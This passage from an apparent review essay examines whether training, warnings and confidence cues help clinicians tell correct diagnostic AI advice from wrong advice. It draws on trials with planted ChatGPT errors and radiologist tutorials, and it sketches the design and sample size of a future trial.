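The sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiment was a few sentences long and hardly changed what people thought of the AI. A hospital, by contrast, can spend days teaching clinicians how an aid works, show them cases it got wrong and let them practise with it. Such a course could change five things, which researchers have to measure in different ways.

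| What may change | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the aid | Test questions about what it does well and badly |
| Trust | Questions about whether it will help |
| Distrust | Questions about whether it may mislead or harm |
| Overall acceptance | The share of all its advice that clinicians accept |
| Ability to tell right advice from wrong | Acceptance of right advice compared with acceptance of wrong advice |

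Training improves calibration only if clinicians get better at telling right advice from wrong, and everything else in the table can change without that improvement. A radiologist may learn that an aid often mistakes blood vessels for nodules and still fail to recognise a vessel when the aid flags one. A course about the aid's failures may also just make her accept less of its advice, whether right or wrong, like the clinician in the 100-case example.

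To test whether a course produces calibrated reliance, researchers have to compare trained clinicians with untrained ones. Ideally they would assign clinicians to the two groups at random, because physicians who volunteer for a course on AI may be more enthusiastic about AI, or more careful, than those who don't. They also have to give clinicians both right and wrong advice. Several teams have given trained clinicians wrong advice, but they didn't include an untrained group.

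### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best-known example, a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The trial found that physicians made worse diagnoses after seeing flawed ChatGPT suggestions. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically, the skill that the trial went on to test.

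The physicians had 75 minutes for the six invented cases and could use their usual reference sources as well as ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of ChatGPT-4o's six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps in each answer, without knowing which group it came from.

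| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the drop in accuracy in the flawed cases, because half the cases in the second group had no planted error. If both groups did equally well when the advice had no planted error, the second group got about 62% of its first-choice diagnoses right in the flawed cases, a fall of 29 points. That assumption may be wrong, since a physician who notices an error in one case might become warier of good advice in the next.

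Some physicians may never have seen the errors, since about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the other 30% ignored it throughout, the fall among those who consulted it would be about 41 points.

But over-reliance may not explain the whole fall. The comparison group had good advice on the same cases and may have done better because of it. Suppose physicians diagnose 75% of such cases correctly alone and 90% with good advice. A physician who rejected every planted error would still have to work out the diagnoses herself, so she would score 75%, 15 points below the comparison group, without ever over-relying. Separating the loss of good advice from the harm done by bad advice would require a third group that works without ChatGPT.

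*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), describes a trial by Teng and colleagues with 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. The students answered 25 examination questions with no AI, with reliable explanations from a language model, or with authoritative but flawed ones. The reliable explanations did not improve their answers. Students given the flawed explanations did significantly worse than those with no AI, and they tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

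Qualified physicians know far more than such students, but Teng and colleagues' result still makes it more likely that much of the fall in Pakistan was due to over-reliance, especially because the errors were meant to be recognisable.

The Pakistani trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't make physicians safe from wrong advice. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because all 44 physicians had taken the course and the researchers randomised only the errors. Untrained physicians might have done much worse with the flawed advice, or just as well. An earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, leaves the same question open, because all 60 physicians had been trained in AI and the researchers randomised access to a language model.

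### Tutorials that improved knowledge

In the Netherlands, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) varied the training, but only between two versions. For *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, they recruited 20 radiologists and residents from seven hospitals and introduced them to an aid that marks lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are malignant. Everyone saw three example scans showing obvious cancers, false alarms and missed nodules. An "informative" tutorial explained the aid's abilities and pitfalls step by step, while a "reflective" tutorial gave the same explanation but also asked four questions about those abilities and pitfalls and gave feedback on the answers.

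On 11 questions about what the aid could and could not do, the radiologists' average score rose from 5.7 before the tutorial to 8.6 after it. The reflective version had no detectable advantage. Neither version significantly changed the radiologists' trust in the aid.

Each radiologist then read seven scans, first alone and then with the aid. After seeing its output, they changed the number of nodules in 27 of 140 readings, the estimated probability of malignancy in 32 and the follow-up advice in 12. The type of tutorial made no significant difference to how often they made these changes. Ewals and colleagues had only ten people per tutorial, so they could have missed a moderate effect. They also had no untutored group, so they could not test whether having a tutorial made a difference.

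The number of changes also measures acceptance and is of little use for judging calibration. The follow-up advice is more informative, because two expert radiologists had agreed on the right answer for each scan. The participants gave the right advice in 94 readings alone and in 100 with the aid. Seven of their 12 changes turned wrong advice into right advice, and one did the reverse. The ratio is encouraging, but it combines both tutorials. All seven patients had lung cancer, so a radiologist who raised her estimate of malignancy whenever the aid did would never have moved further from the truth. Among ordinary patients, most of whom do not have cancer, the same habit would cause false alarms.

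Trust fell among the radiologists who saw explanations, which listed each nodule's characteristics. Some of them noticed that the aid gave different predictions for nodules with similar characteristics. Two expert radiologists had written the lists, though participants believed the software had, so the apparent inconsistency did not show how the model worked. Ewals and colleagues measured trust with 12 statements and reversed the scores for the negative ones, so they could not tell whether these radiologists had come to expect less help from the aid or had begun to expect it to mislead them.

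Educators who rely on knowledge tests or on clinicians' opinions of their own skill could easily conclude that a course had worked when reliance had not improved. *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* followed medical students through 12 months of clinical rotations, in which experienced doctors supervised their use of AI tools. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported more AI literacy, which was associated with higher scores for critical thinking. As Ong and colleagues point out, the 372 students rated themselves. Teng's students, whose answers were checked, became more confident with a language model but not more accurate. Ong and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because one study supervised students working through real cases and the other gave students a test. The self-ratings could also explain part of the difference.

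*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also checked answers. The 185 second-year medical students in the study heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then ranked possible diagnoses for one case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most. Because everyone heard the lecture, its effect is unknown.

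The students also rated how much the chatbot had influenced them. Both those who improved and those who got worse reported more influence than those whose accuracy had not changed. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. The ratings are weak support for this, since students were asked how much the chatbot had influenced them, not whether the influence was for the better. The 26 students who moved away from the right diagnosis are better evidence.

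### Warning people that the aid makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a randomised experiment on something closer to training, though its participants were 175 university students, not clinicians, with an average age of 18 and a half. They imagined that they were diagnosing a fictitious disease and classified tissue samples by the proportions of dark and light cells. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was correct 80% of the time, and told a third nothing about its accuracy.

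This design is useful for the dispute about distrust because "20% wrong" and "80% correct" carry the same information. Any difference in behavior between the two groups must therefore come from the emphasis on error, not from new knowledge of the AI's accuracy. The main finding, as stated in the title, is that a warning reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias.

The reduction could reflect selective vigilance or only a general reluctance to follow the AI. A single sentence before a task that students can learn in minutes is also very different from a course for physicians. But the same two sentences would be easy to test with radiologists and real scans at the start of a hospital's training.

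### Asking physicians to judge the aid's advice

Training changes what a clinician knows before she sees a case, whereas a question, warning or rating on the screen changes what she sees while deciding. The two can have the same short-term effect. But a radiologist who depends on warnings needs a system that shows them, while one who has learned to recognise an aid's mistakes may be able to do so on another hospital's computer.

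*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested a question as a way to calibrate physicians' trust in diagnostic software. None of its 20 Japanese physicians received training, although the paper is sometimes read as a study of training. They read 20 medical histories that real patients had entered on a tablet, each with the software's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. The correct diagnosis was on the list in ten cases and missing in the other ten. Half the physicians were also asked, in each case, to consider whether the correct diagnosis was on the list and to answer yes or no.

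Having to answer the question did not improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy. Those who had to answer it diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to 4 points better, so a large improvement is unlikely despite the small sample.

Their answers show how hard the judgement was.

| | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis missing |
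|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was on the list | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was missing | 13 | 36 |

Participants could tell good lists from bad ones to some extent (a d′ of about 0.77), but they accepted nearly two-thirds of the bad ones. Overall they were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who always answered yes.

Physicians diagnosed the patient correctly in 54.5% of cases when they judged the list correctly and in 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues see this as a sign that more precise calibration might improve diagnosis. But physicians could easily have judged the list correctly because they already knew the diagnosis. A physician who knows that a patient has appendicitis only has to look for it on the list, while one who has no idea what is wrong can hardly tell whether the answer is there.

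The question may have made physicians trust the software more. Afterwards, physicians who had answered the question typically expected the software's lists to be right about 70% of the time. The others expected 45%, which was much closer to the truth. With ten physicians in each group, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, asking people to judge an aid without telling them how accurate their judgments were could raise their trust without changing their calibration.

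Sakamoto and colleagues think the physicians lacked information. They cite an earlier experiment with simulated drones in which a system warned people who kept relying on an AI after its accuracy fell, and their performance improved. For their next trial, they plan to tell physicians the software's accuracy in advance and to alert those who trust it too much or too little. They estimate they would need about 158 participants.

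### Telling physicians how far to trust the advice

The group behind the 2025 Pakistani trial has since tested cues that do contain information. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time everyone received deliberate errors in three of the six. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a rating of the recommendation for each case, shown as a number and as a coloured traffic light. For each rating, the researchers averaged the scores of three language models from different families.

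Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). All 72 physicians already had training, because the trial required at least ten hours of instruction on a language model, with hands-on practice, according to its registry entry. Training therefore cannot explain the difference, which measures what the cues add for trained physicians.

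The gain is an average over six cases, three with correct advice and three with wrong advice. Very different effects could produce the same average, and their consequences would differ in a clinic, where an aid would be wrong much less than half the time. The figures below are invented, except for the 7.6.

| Possible effect of the cues | Change with right advice | Change with wrong advice | Average when half the advice is wrong | Average when a tenth is wrong |
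|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians catch more errors and otherwise do the same | 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| Physicians become warier of all advice | −4.8 | +20.0 | +7.6 | −2.3 |
| Physicians reason better in every case | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |

In the second row, the cues help in the trial and do slight harm in the clinic. That outcome is less likely here than with a general warning, because a traffic light that changes from case to case can lower physicians' caution in some cases and raise it in others. But only separate scores for cases with right advice and cases with wrong advice can show whether it occurs.

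The design also makes it hard to tell whether good calibration came from the physicians' own judgment or from the lights. A physician who accepts recommendations with a green light and rejects those with a red one will look well calibrated if the lights are accurate, even though she is only following the output of the three language models. Her patients would still benefit, but less so if the lights were wrong, and the planted errors may have made the lights look more accurate than they would normally be. Other models have no particular reason to repeat a mistake that researchers inserted into one model's answer, but models trained on similar text may well repeat a mistake that ChatGPT made by itself. The physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

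Since Qazi and colleagues always showed the two cues together, they could not tell which one helped. The benchmark figure may have been less useful because it was the same for every case. It could change how much advice physicians accepted, but not help them decide which advice to accept.

Cues could also depend on the clinician. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that AI assistants should change their behaviour when a user's trust is very high or very low. The proposal is based partly on an experiment in which medical doctors accepted 26% of an AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. This is a much stronger association than the one Küper and colleagues found among dermatologists. The paper also links very low trust to a different kind of inappropriate reliance. Such an assistant would place trust on a single scale, so it would not adjust its behaviour for a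 torn clinician, who would score in the middle.

### What a course should teach, and how to test it

On the two-dimensional view, a good course should give clinicians reasons both to trust and to distrust an aid. A radiologist would see cancers that the aid found and her colleagues missed, which should raise her trust, and the aid's typical mistakes, which should raise her distrust. For her distrust to be "healthy" in Peters and Visser's sense, she would have to connect it with those mistakes and not with the aid as a whole.

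Someone who thinks trust and distrust form a single scale could teach from the same slides, aiming for what Lee and See call specificity, or trust that varies with the kind of image. Someone who would study only reliance could use them too, and would ask only whether the radiologist's decisions improved. The three positions therefore differ less on what to teach than on what happens in the radiologist's mind when the training works.

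A trial could test this by randomly assigning radiologists to one of four lessons of equal length. All four would state the aid's overall accuracy and differ only in their examples. Before and after the lesson, the radiologists would answer questions about benefit and harm, with favourable and unfavourable wording for each.

| Lesson | Two-dimensional prediction | One-dimensional prediction |
|---|---|---|
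| An unrelated topic | Neither score changes. | Neither score changes. |
| Cases where the aid was right and radiologists were wrong | Trust rises, and distrust changes little. | Trust rises, and distrust falls by about as much. |
| Cases where the aid was wrong and radiologists were right | Distrust rises, and trust changes little. | Distrust rises, and trust falls by about as much. |
| Both kinds of case | Both scores rise. | The effects largely cancel, and neither score changes much. |

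The last row matters most. The modest version of the two-dimensional view would predict smaller rises there than the orthogonal version.

The test would also measure how the radiologists use the aid, as well as their attitudes toward it. After the lesson, they would read new scans and record a first opinion on each before seeing the aid's advice, which would be right on some and wrong on others. The two-dimensional view predicts that radiologists who had seen both kinds of case during the lesson would be best at telling right advice from wrong.

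Even if they were, distrust might not be the reason. Someone who has just learned what the aid's false alarms look like can recognise the next one without feeling wary of the aid. A fifth group could help to separate the effects of wariness and knowledge. Its members would see the same successes and failures as the fourth group, but without any explanation of how to recognise a failure. If they also became better at rejecting wrong advice and still accepted right advice, wariness would probably explain some of the improvement. If only the fourth group improved, the useful part of the lesson would be the knowledge of how to recognise a failure.

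Such a trial would have to be much larger than the Dutch one. Suppose each radiologist reads 60 scans, 20 of them with wrong advice, and radiologists on average accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. If the true gap between those rates varies among radiologists with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, chance variation from scan to scan raises the standard deviation of the measured gap to about 17 points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an 8-point increase in the gap, the trial would need about 75 radiologists in each group, or 375 in all. The researchers should calculate d′ as well as the gap, and repeat the readings some months later to see whether the effect lasts.

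A simpler study is enough for a hospital that only wants to know whether its own course works. The hospital could train a random half of its radiologists this month and the other half later. In between, both halves would read the same scans, some with correct advice from the diagnostic aid and some with incorrect advice. The study would need about 150 radiologists, so several hospitals might have to run it together, but it would not require a questionnaire.
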